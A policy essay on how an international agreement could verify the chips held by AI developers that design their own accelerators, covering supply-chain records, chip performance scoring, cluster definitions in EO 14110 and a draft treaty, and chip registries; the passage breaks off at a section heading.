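# Verifying the Compute of AI Developers That Make Their Own Chips

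## In-house chips and what a verifier has to establish

Compute verification means checking how much artificial intelligence (AI) hardware a country or company has and how it is used. Governments would need it if they agreed to limit or slow AI development, since neither side would take the other's word that it was complying. The most important hardware is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor designed to train or run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are accelerators.

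Chips attract this attention because they are physical. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that hardware is easier to put under verifiable control than the data or algorithms that also go into an AI model. It adds that specialized chips far outperform other processors, so a developer cannot easily do without them.

An outsider can count chips most easily when one firm makes them and another buys them. Nvidia sells merchant chips, meaning chips offered on the open market, and each sale leaves an invoice between independent firms. But the largest American AI companies now also design accelerators for their own use. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Nvidia still holds about 70 percent of the market, and cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips will grow by 44.6 percent in 2026, compared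 with 16.1 percent for merchant GPUs. If custom chips keep growing faster, Nvidia's order book will cover a smaller share of the world's AI hardware each year.

An in-house accelerator is one designed by or for the firm that mainly operates it. Google is a vertically integrated developer because it designs TPUs, runs them in its own data centers and trains its own models on them. It can do all of this without selling a finished chip to an unrelated buyer.

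### From a design to a data center

Google's Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, shows how an in-house chip is developed. Engineers first decide on the architecture, which covers the chip's arithmetic units, how much memory it can access, and how it connects to other chips. Turning that architecture into a layout that a factory can print takes different skills, and Google shares this work with Broadcom and MediaTek. Few companies do it at scale. Broadcom and Marvell together hold roughly 95 percent of the custom AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware. Marvell works with Amazon and Microsoft.

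The finished layout goes to a foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC prints many copies of the circuit, called dies, on each round silicon wafer, a process that takes hundreds of steps and months to complete. Some dies fail, and foundries closely guard the share that work, called the yield. Someone who knows only how many wafers were used therefore does not know how many working chips were made.

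An AI processor die needs fast memory beside it. Each Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM outside China. Packaging then joins the processor dies and memory stacks on a common base, so there are no accelerators to count before this step. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, is currently a tighter bottleneck than printing wafers. TSMC had capacity to package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 and is aiming for 120,000 to 130,000 in 2026.

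Server makers mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks. High-speed links join racks into a pod, a group of accelerators that works as one machine. The largest Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, while Amazon's Trainium3 comes in units of 144. (Such groupings are surprisingly awkward to define in an agreement.) The racks go to a data center, where staff record their arrival, connect them and switch them on.

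Firms along the way keep records for their own reasons, mostly to get paid and to trace faults. The usual ones are these:

| Step | Who normally holds the record | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and layout | Developer and design partner | Chip types, with no quantities |
| Wafer manufacture | Foundry | Wafers started and finished, dies that pass testing |
| Memory | HBM maker | Stacks shipped, by customer |
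| Packaging | Packaging plant | Dies and stacks received, working packages, scrap |
| Delivery of chips | Design partner and developer | Units ordered, invoiced and paid for |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Boards and racks, usually with serial numbers |
| Installation | Developer | Equipment in the fixed-asset register (the firm's internal ledger of what it owns) and machines that answer on the network |

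None of these documents is public in a form that would let an outsider count one company's chips. The figures that do become public tend to combine several customers. For example, Broadcom has about 15 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, or some 150,000 wafers, according to Tom's Hardware, but that total doesn't show how the capacity is divided among Broadcom's six large customers for custom accelerators.

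### Where the sales record went

Google's TPUs have sales records, though people sometimes describe in-house fleets as lacking them. Google buys the chips through Broadcom, which has worked with it on every generation since 2014. Those purchases produce orders, invoices and payments, as do purchases of wafers, memory and packaging further up the supply chain. There is no final sale from a chip company to an independent data center operator, so a verifier who wants a commercial record of Google's fleet has to look upstream, among Google's suppliers.

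That record is valuable evidence because Broadcom and Google are separate companies with separate auditors. To hide a batch of chips on paper, both would have to falsify their books, and the foundry and memory makers would have to go along or fail to notice. The foundry and memory makers mostly manufacture in Taiwan and South Korea, beyond the direct reach of an American developer or the US government. But a verifier would also need cooperation from the governments of Taiwan and South Korea, which may not have joined the agreement.

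In other respects, Broadcom's record of a custom-chip sale is less useful to a verifier than an Nvidia invoice. Nvidia GPUs are catalogue products with known specifications and many buyers, so an inspector can buy one and learn what it does. For a custom chip, the inspector has to rely on what the developer and its design partner declare. Broadcom also has a commercial reason to protect a customer of twelve years. Outsiders can get even the basic facts of a deal wrong. After wide reports that OpenAI was behind a $10 billion Broadcom order, the head of Broadcom's chip business joked on television that OpenAI had not sent him the purchase order yet. A verifier with the right to read purchase orders could avoid such mistakes instead of relying on press reports.

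The share of the record held outside the developer also varies by firm. Amazon has owned a chip design house, Annapurna Labs, since 2015, so more of its design work starts inside the company than Google's does. Huawei's Ascend chips come from SMIC, a Chinese foundry, so Huawei and its most important supplier are under the same government.

Google's case is more complicated because it now also sells TPUs to outside customers. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) list Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the buyers and note that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, reported the sales in November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in July 2026 that TPUs had first reached customers' own data centers in the second quarter, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Alphabet did not name the customers, and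 revenue so far was small, though it expected more in 2027. Google still keeps most TPUs for its own work or to rent out through its cloud service.

A TPU that Broadcom delivers may end up in a Google building running a Google model, in a Google building running a rival's model under a rental contract, or in another company's building. Google earns revenue from a rented chip but still owns it, so only an outright sale produces an invoice like the one for a merchant chip. Supplier deliveries therefore no longer equal Google's fleet, even approximately. Someone has to subtract the chips that went to outside customers and then make sure that those customers declare them. If Google deducts 50,000 chips as sold and the buyer reports none, those chips are missing from the accounts even though they are all still in their racks.

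### What a verifier has to find out

For a fleet like this, a verifier has to establish how many chips exist, where they are, what they are used for, and whether the developer has left anything out.

A verifier first has to establish how many chips the developer has, because everything else depends on that number. Supplier records give one figure, for chips made and delivered, and the developer's declaration (its formal statement of chips, sites and uses) gives another. If the two still differ after allowing for sales, breakage and chips still in crates, someone has to explain the difference.

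Location matters because an inspector has to go to a chip to examine it. It would matter less if serious AI work required one enormous building, which a satellite could find. For planning purposes, Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, inspectors would need to check small sites as well as large ones.

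It is harder to verify how chips are used, because a rack that trains a new model looks the same to an inspector as one that answers customers' questions. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, in which a state watches another through satellites and intelligence without its help, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected side actively demonstrates its compliance. Unilateral methods can reveal the broad outlines of a country's investment in computing and power, but little about what the machines compute. Verifying rules about computation therefore requires cooperation. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify such rules for data centers today, but that five years of serious effort could change that. In-house fleets complicate verification further because the same pods may serve the owner's research, its consumer products and outside tenants. By October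 2025, for example, Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic, so the hardware's owner and the model's developer were different companies.

The other answers are not enough because a developer may have left some chips out of its declaration. Every declared chip may be present, in the right building and doing permitted work, while undeclared chips run at a site inspectors don't know about.

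Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that the declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. For chips, errors about number, place or use make a declaration incorrect, and a missing chip or site makes it incomplete.

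The IAEA learned from Iraq and North Korea to check separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found the declared material where it was supposed to be. After the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, and some of the work had been done in other buildings at the complex the IAEA had been visiting. Iraq's declarations had been largely correct but far from complete. In 1992 North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium from a single round of reprocessing, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several rounds. Inspectors found that gap by testing whether the declared history was physically consistent, without first discovering a hidden site. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information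 and wider access, largely so that they can look for what a state has not declared.

The analogy works well for correctness, which may even be easier to verify for chips. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, which are always measured with some error, whereas chips can be counted. The analogy is less encouraging for completeness. Enrichment sheds microscopic particles that an inspector can pick up with a cloth, but an AI chip gives off heat and draws electricity, as all computers do.

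### The example firm

Real fleets are secret, so the example here is an invented firm with round numbers. It declares 1,024,000 accelerators of its own design, housed in 16,000 racks of 64 chips and spread evenly over 10 sites. Each chip draws 1 kilowatt in total and can perform 10^15 operations a second. That speed is close to the peak of an Nvidia H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the fleet amounts to roughly a million H100-equivalents, the usual unit for comparing different chips.

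Each site then has 1,600 racks and 102,400 chips, and draws about 102 megawatts. The whole fleet draws just over a gigawatt. A fleet of this size is large but plausible. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had deployed more than a million Trainium processors, and Anthropic has committed to using up to a million TPUs.

Suppose a firm declares 102,400 chips at one site and inspectors find 100,000. The declaration is incorrect, and the firm has to account for the missing 2,400. Now suppose the counts at all ten declared sites match exactly, but the firm also runs an undeclared eleventh site with 10,240 chips, equal to 1 percent of the declared fleet. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and recounting the chips at the ten declared sites won't reveal the eleventh.

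One percent sounds like a rounding error, but it is more than a full Ironwood pod. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,240 such chips would perform

10,240 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The largest training runs are now considerably bigger, and whether a run of that size would matter under an international agreement depends on the limit the parties set. A verifier who can account for 99 percent of the fleet still could not rule out a 10^25 run on the rest. A hidden site for those chips would need about 10 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data center can supply.

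### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty requires developers to declare their chips or governments to let inspectors count them. The United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced models, have so far only held talks.

After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to establish a dialogue on AI. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the US kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and both governments confirmed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs.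 The White House also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not make clear which incidents would trigger the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent afterwards described one point of agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). This is an odd starting point for a verifier, since Harack and colleagues rate rules for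 AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to verify, now or in five years.

The US and China are still quarrelling over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced accelerators, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. The fewer Nvidia chips China buys, the less Nvidia's invoices reveal about Chinese computing. China also has a reason not to make an honest declaration, since it would show the US how well its export controls are working.

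In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. He proposes that each country improve safety on its own account and share some information about how, with a binding deal as a bonus. He concedes that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

Employees of the AI companies have also pressed for something stronger. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They signed as individuals, but Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies. It also stresses that the statement does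 not call for a stop. The statement does not specify what the tools would be. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed building them with the White House.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that are already testing verification tools, both on merchant chips rather than in-house ones. Amodo's own pilot reruns samples of AI work to check what a rack of Nvidia H200s has been doing. At the startup Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks on racks of H100 servers. Amodo builds such tools and has an interest in their success, but Lucid's arrangement is the right way to find out whether they work, because the attackers control the test plan and publish the failures.

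## Defining the chips and clusters that must be declared

A developer has to declare only what the agreement's definitions cover and can legally keep everything else secret. A gap in the definitions can therefore do more damage than a false declaration, which inspectors have a chance of catching. Developers that make their own hardware can exploit such gaps more easily. Nvidia designs for many customers and can't easily change a GPU to suit one treaty, but a vertically integrated developer chooses its own chips, network and software, and can design all of them to stay below a threshold.

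A 2023 US executive order and a 2025 draft treaty both define the clusters of chips that a developer must report. Their thresholds differ by a factor of several thousand, and both depend on how one measures chip speed.

### Scoring a chip

Accelerators spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Makers advertise a peak speed, which is how many of these operations the chip could do each second if every part of it were busy. The peak depends on precision, or how many bits the chip uses for each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but faster to process. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the chip's peak as 2,307 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 4,614 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

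Google's newer training chip, TPU 8t, can also use 4-bit numbers. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives its 4-bit peak as 12,600 trillion operations per second and reports that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's throughput. That 4-bit peak is 5.5 times Ironwood's 16-bit peak, but TPU 8t's 8-bit peak should be about 6,300 trillion, only 37 percent above Ironwood's 8-bit peak.

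H100-equivalents can correct for this. The draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP multiplies speed by the length of the numbers:

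TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 accounts for the multiplication and the addition in each step. Makers' advertised speeds already include both, so the score is the advertised speed times the number of bits. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and Ironwood scores 4,614 × 8 = 36,912, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. Ironwood's 16-bit speed gives the same result.

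The table below compares several chips with an H100. The second column uses each chip's fastest published floating-point format (a format for numbers that can include fractions), regardless of how many bits each number has.

| Chip | TPP | Fastest format, unweighted | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
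| Google Trillium (v6e) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Google TPU 8t | 3.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Google TPU 8i | 2.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | – |

The Ascend 950 matches an H100 if operations aren't weighted by bit length, but has only half its TPP. Even that figure is partly a guess. A Chinese trade report, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), gives totals of 10^18 8-bit and 2 × 10^18 4-bit operations a second for a machine that Huawei exhibited with 1,024 chips and that can expand to 8,192. The figures in the table are these totals divided by 1,024, on the assumption that they describe the machine as exhibited, since dividing by 8,192 would make the new chip implausibly slow. The report also gives 256 terabytes of shared memory, but not how much of it is high-bandwidth memory, so the last two columns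 are blank. For a treaty, Huawei would have to supply a specification sheet, and someone would have to test a chip against it.

A chip's score can also double or halve depending on which operations are counted. StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU a massive leap in AI inference performance* credits Trillium with 1,836 trillion 8-bit operations, twice the figure in Google's own table, apparently because it includes whole-number arithmetic. Chip makers also quote speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The safest rule is to use the highest TPP across all the number formats the silicon can run, including whole numbers, and to exclude sparsity. Formats disabled in software must still count, because a developer could disable one before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

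The definition of a chip that must be declared should include a separate test for memory. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. TPU 8i is slower at arithmetic than 8t but has more memory, and Google sells it mainly for running finished models. An agreement that covered only "training chips" might therefore leave it out, even though Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google also optimized 8i for post-training, the later stages of training. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, also says that both chips can run various workloads. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed but still include a memory limit in their definition of a cluster.

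The minimum score for a covered chip should be low. If it were one H100-equivalent, every Trillium and Ascend 950 would be exempt, including those in an 8,192-chip Ascend machine equivalent to about 4,000 H100s. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so that minimum would exempt much of the Chinese fleet, which the US would be unlikely to accept.

A minimum of a tenth of an H100 would cover these chips, but also some consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about a third of an H100, more than Google's older TPU v5e. The draft treaty acknowledges that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. It largely avoids the need for one by adding up the capacity of a whole cluster. Another option is to exempt consumer products by name. This would be unlikely to exempt in-house accelerators, because developers don't put them in gaming PCs.

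Even the word "chip" needs defining. Each Ironwood package contains two processor dies, which some software treats as separate devices, so an inspector would count 9,216 chips in a full pod while the software lists 18,432. Google's upcoming TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. The package is the better unit because packaging plants count packages and inspectors can see them.

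### The executive order's cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the US government where it was and how powerful it was. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it matters now only as a precedent. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110*, the interim definition covered machines that

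- stood together in a single data center,
- were "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 gigabits a second, and
- had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that a chain of fast links is enough, even if no cable runs directly between two machines.

The order did not specify a precision, an omission that Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. Ironwood shows what difference it makes. At 8 bits, a full pod reaches

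9,216 × 4.614 × 10^15 ≈ 4.25 × 10^19 operations a second,

which agrees with the 42.5 exaflops in Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations a second). Two pods reach 8.5 × 10^19 and escape the threshold, while three reach 1.28 × 10^20 and cross it. At 16 bits it takes five pods. One TPU 8t pod reaches 1.21 × 10^20 and would be reportable by itself, but only if 4-bit operations count, since ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* identifies that figure as a 4-bit one. At 8 bits it would take two pods.

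The result of the link test also depends on whether bandwidth is measured per chip or per host computer. Inside a pod, Ironwood chips communicate through Google's own Inter-Chip Interconnect at 9.6 terabits a second, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). Between pods they use the ordinary data center network, for which Google lists 100 gigabits a second per chip, while the order required more than 100. If bandwidth is measured per chip, each pod would be a separate cluster below the reporting threshold, and Google could put fifty of them in one building without reporting any. But four chips share a host, so the link measured per host is 400 gigabits a second, and all fifty pods form one reportable cluster. A lawyer could also argue that the proprietary links inside a pod are not "data center networking."

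The Commerce Department tried to improve the definition in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal dropped the single-data-center condition, raised the required link speed to over 300 gigabits a second, excluded sparsity and specified that a multiply-and-add counts as two operations, but it still did not name a numerical precision. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

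The 10^20 threshold is far too high for arms control. A cluster just below it, running at 40 percent of its peak, could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, enough to train a model that the same order required developers to report. The example firm's undeclared eleventh site, with 10,240 chips, has only a tenth of the threshold capacity at 16 bits, so the firm could legally have left it out.

The firm could also bring all its declared sites below the threshold. At 16 bits, each site has a capacity of 1.024 × 10^20 operations a second, slightly more than the threshold. If the firm moved 40 of the 1,600 racks at each site into one new building, the ten old sites would each drop to 9.98 × 10^19 and the new one would have 2.6 × 10^19. All 1,024,000 chips would still be running, but none would be reportable. Counting at 8 bits would probably double each chip's score, but the firm could stay below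 the threshold by spreading the chips over 21 sites.

### A threshold of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as one with more than 16 H100-equivalents, measured by computing capacity or by accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work together. To keep a larger set of chips outside the definition, a developer would have to avoid all three conditions, whereas avoiding one was enough under the executive order.

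Seven Ironwood chips exceed the limit on both speed and memory, as do about 33 Ascend 950s, or roughly half of one cabinet. A full Ironwood pod is equivalent to about 21,500 H100s, more than 1,300 times the limit. The executive order's threshold was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, counted at 8-bit precision.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would need a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft starts to monitor training, and two years to reach 10^24, where it bans training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to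 find. They treat all their numbers as guesses and suggest the limit might have to fall to 8.

The low threshold makes splitting very expensive. To keep every group at 15 chips, the example firm would need more than 68,000 separate locations with slow connections between them, instead of the 11 buildings that were enough to get around the order. The draft also forbids parties from breaking up clusters or moving chips between sites to evade monitoring. That ban would be hard to enforce without the low threshold, because companies have many innocent reasons to spread out their computers and an inspector would have to prove intent.

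The executive order only asked a handful of American companies for information, whereas the draft is meant to stop large training runs everywhere. It therefore uses a broad definition, even though this would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses. A milder agreement could set a higher threshold, but it would still be wise to copy the alternative tests.

### Where one cluster ends and the next begins

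An agreement could define a cluster as all the chips at one site, on one network, managed by one piece of software, or owned by one company.

Sites are the easiest to verify because inspectors can visit them and satellites can photograph the larger ones. But large training runs no longer have to fit in one building. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's Virgo network can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one fabric (a single network of switches), and that its software can combine more than a million TPUs in one training cluster. A million chips would need at least eight such fabrics. AlgeriaTech's *What Google Actually Announced at Next ’26* says the 134,000 chips share one data center and the larger cluster extends beyond it. A definition based on sites would count that cluster as several smaller ones.

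Link speed is a better guide to what a group of chips can do, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. But it is hard to use because each maker builds its links differently, and some makers can rearrange theirs at will.

Google joins Ironwood chips in cubes of 64. Optical circuit switches, which redirect beams of light from one fiber to another, connect up to 144 cubes into a pod of 9,216 chips, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* describes. Google uses the switches to route around broken hardware automatically. The same switches can divide a pod into smaller machines and rejoin them, so an inspector's map of the network may be out of date within hours. The definition should therefore cover all the connections that the installed equipment can make, including those not in use.

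Amazon's Trainium3 chips are linked all-to-all through switches, according to NAND Research, so any chip can reach any other without passing data from neighbor to neighbor, as chips in Google's pods do. Each Trainium3 unit has only 144 chips, and larger systems depend on the data center's general network. If "cluster" meant a group of chips on the maker's own high-speed links, a million Google chips would form about 109 clusters, and a million Trainium3 chips would form nearly 7,000.

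Huawei's equivalent is UnifiedBus, called Lingqu in Chinese. Each cabinet of the Ascend 950 machine holds 64 accelerators joined by electrical links. Optical fibers and switches connect the cabinets into a system of up to 8,192 chips, which ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) calls a single logical supercomputer. Even this machine would reach 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second at 4 bits, about a sixth of the executive order's threshold.

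Huawei's previous generation of machines would have fallen even further below the order's threshold. Huawei told its annual conference that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of its older Ascend 910C chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The standard model has 384 chips. To reach 10^20 operations a second, a supernode of that size would need chips 56 times as fast as an Ironwood. If their owners keep the supernodes in separate data centers, a definition like the order's would not cover hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Scher and colleagues, however, list the 384-chip machine by name as a covered cluster.

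A boundary based on common scheduling would treat all chips as one cluster if the same software assigns them work. This comes closest in principle to what a verifier wants to know, because it follows a training run across buildings and network types. But only the developer can see the scheduler, and its engineers can split it in two during an inspection. The test could also be too broad, since a cloud company may use the same software to manage a translation service and a frontier training run. It works better as a supplementary test, like the draft's clause on chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", which would let a verifying body act on leaked documents or a whistleblower's account.

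The last option is to count every chip a company owns. The example firm would have to report its 1,024,000 chips however it arranged or connected them. But it could lower its total by moving some to a subsidiary or leasing them from a friendly investor. An agreement would therefore have to count every chip that a company owns, leases or controls, and accept that some chips will appear in two companies' totals. A company total also doesn't include the chips' locations, which inspectors would need.

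### Declaring every chip however it is wired

All of these boundaries depend on things a developer can change more easily than the chips themselves. An agreement could avoid the problem by requiring developers to declare every covered chip, wherever it is and whatever it is connected to.

Declaring every chip, rather than only those in large clusters, makes in-house fleets easier to verify because the declaration can be checked directly against deliveries. The supplier records that a verifier relies on don't show which cluster a chip will join. If a verifier knows that a developer received 1.1 million chips, but the developer declares only its large clusters, the verifier can't tell whether the undeclared chips are hidden or in groups too small to report. A complete declaration also covers chips in a warehouse, which have no network links but could be running within weeks.

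Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and decided against it. They expect few loose chips to remain once parties have catalogued all the clusters, and count on whistleblowers to expose new ones. That is reasonable for individual H100s that have passed through many hands. Their draft already comes close to universal tracking for new production, since it requires monitoring all AI chips from manufacture until they are installed in a declared cluster. A vertically integrated developer has most of its chips in a few large fleets and needs an inventory for its own purposes, so there is less reason not to register all of them.

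The main drawback of a universal rule is that it covers computing nobody is worried about. Google originally built TPUs for tasks such as voice recognition and translation, and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities. Someone would have to declare the chips behind all of these services. Rivals and foreign governments could use the figures to learn how much capacity Google keeps for each business, and customers with TPUs in their own buildings would have to file their own reports.

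The paperwork seems manageable, since a database with a million entries is small by these companies' standards. Inspections are a bigger problem, because a verifying body can't treat a university's 32 chips like a 100-megawatt data center. The agreement could require a declaration for every chip and use cluster size to decide how closely to inspect. A university with a few chips might need only an annual statement and face a small chance of a visit, while a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s would have regular inspections. The cluster definition would still matter, because a developer that got under a threshold would be inspected less closely, but its chips would still be counted.

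Such a system could start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one option, giving parties 10 days to declare and consolidate data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They acknowledge that this would give a state more opportunities to hide chips before the rule reached its smaller sites. Requiring the total number of chips on the first day, and their locations in stages, would reduce that risk, because a developer would already have counted any chips it later moved to a secret site.

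## Declaring and registering chips that are never sold

A declaration that gives only a developer's total number of chips is hard to check. If the example firm declares 1,024,000 chips and an inspector finds one in a rack, the inspector can't tell whether the total includes it. A chip registry avoids this problem by giving each chip a unique identity and tracking it from manufacture to destruction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no central tracking of AI chips, although millions were already in use. Registries for in-house chips are still proposals, and the closest legal precedent comes from the chemical industry.

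### What an entry contains

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days to submit a register of its clusters. The register must list the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". That qualifier is a loophole for in-house chips, because the developer decides whether its chips carry identifiers and could leave them off the next generation.

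A usable entry needs seven facts about a chip: its type, identity, site, rack, status, owner and operator. The type links the chip to a specification sheet and so to its score in H100-equivalents. An inspector needs the site and rack to find the chip. The status records whether it is in use, in storage, in transit or under repair, which the inspector needs to know to interpret an empty slot in a rack. Owner and operator need separate fields because a developer may lease its chips. The draft's list leaves out status, owner and operator.

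Developers will dislike handing over a list of racks because it would show rivals how they build their clusters and show an enemy where to attack. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent from START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, under which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams through a classified agreement. Alternatively, the developer could give the verifying body only site totals and a hash, a short code computed from the complete list. If the developer computes the hash in the right way, it can later reveal one rack's entries and prove that they were in the original list. But the verifying body couldn't search the whole list for mistakes, such as two companies declaring the same chip.

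### Keeping the registry current

Under the draft, parties update their registers at least every 90 days. They announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead, wait for approval from the treaty's technical body and let inspectors watch. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. These rules are strict, but the easiest way to explain a missing chip is to claim it was scrapped, and a firm that designs its own accelerators is unusually good at repairing broken ones.

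Repairs don't fit the 14-day rule because chip failures aren't planned. If 2 percent of the example firm's chips failed each year, technicians would remove 20,480 of them, or about 56 a day. A more practical rule would require advance notice for moves between sites and a prompt log entry for moves within one. The repair workshop would have to be a declared site with its own inventory, because otherwise the firm could move chips from its ten inspected data centers to a building that inspectors don't visit.

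Repairs can also break the link between a chip and its entry. If the identity belongs to the circuit board, a technician who moves a working package to another board leaves the entry attached to the wrong chip. The identity should therefore belong to the package.

### Why a sale is the wrong trigger

Scher and Thiergart describe an ownership registry in which chip owners and data center operators tell a central regulator what they own and where it is. Each sale requires an update with the new owner and location. They think governments could set this up in less than a year, given political will like that in the US after the September 11 attacks. However, they have little confidence in most of their time estimates.

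In principle, a registry that requires owners to report their chips covers in-house chips, since Google, for example, owns its TPUs. But there may be no seller's records to compare with the owner's report, so the registry depends on the developer to report that the chip exists.

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, and a registry could count that purchase as a sale. But a developer could avoid the rule by ordering wafers directly from a foundry, buying memory separately and hiring a packaging plant to join them, because nobody would then have sold it an AI chip.

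Registering chips when they are exported would cover some countries' chips better than others'. TPUs made in Taiwan have to cross a border to reach an American data center, so a rule covering all exports would cover them, though a rule covering only exports to restricted countries would not. Ascend chips that SMIC makes for Chinese data centers never leave China. An agreement based on exports would therefore register many American in-house chips and very few Chinese ones, which the US would be unlikely to accept.

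### When to open the entry

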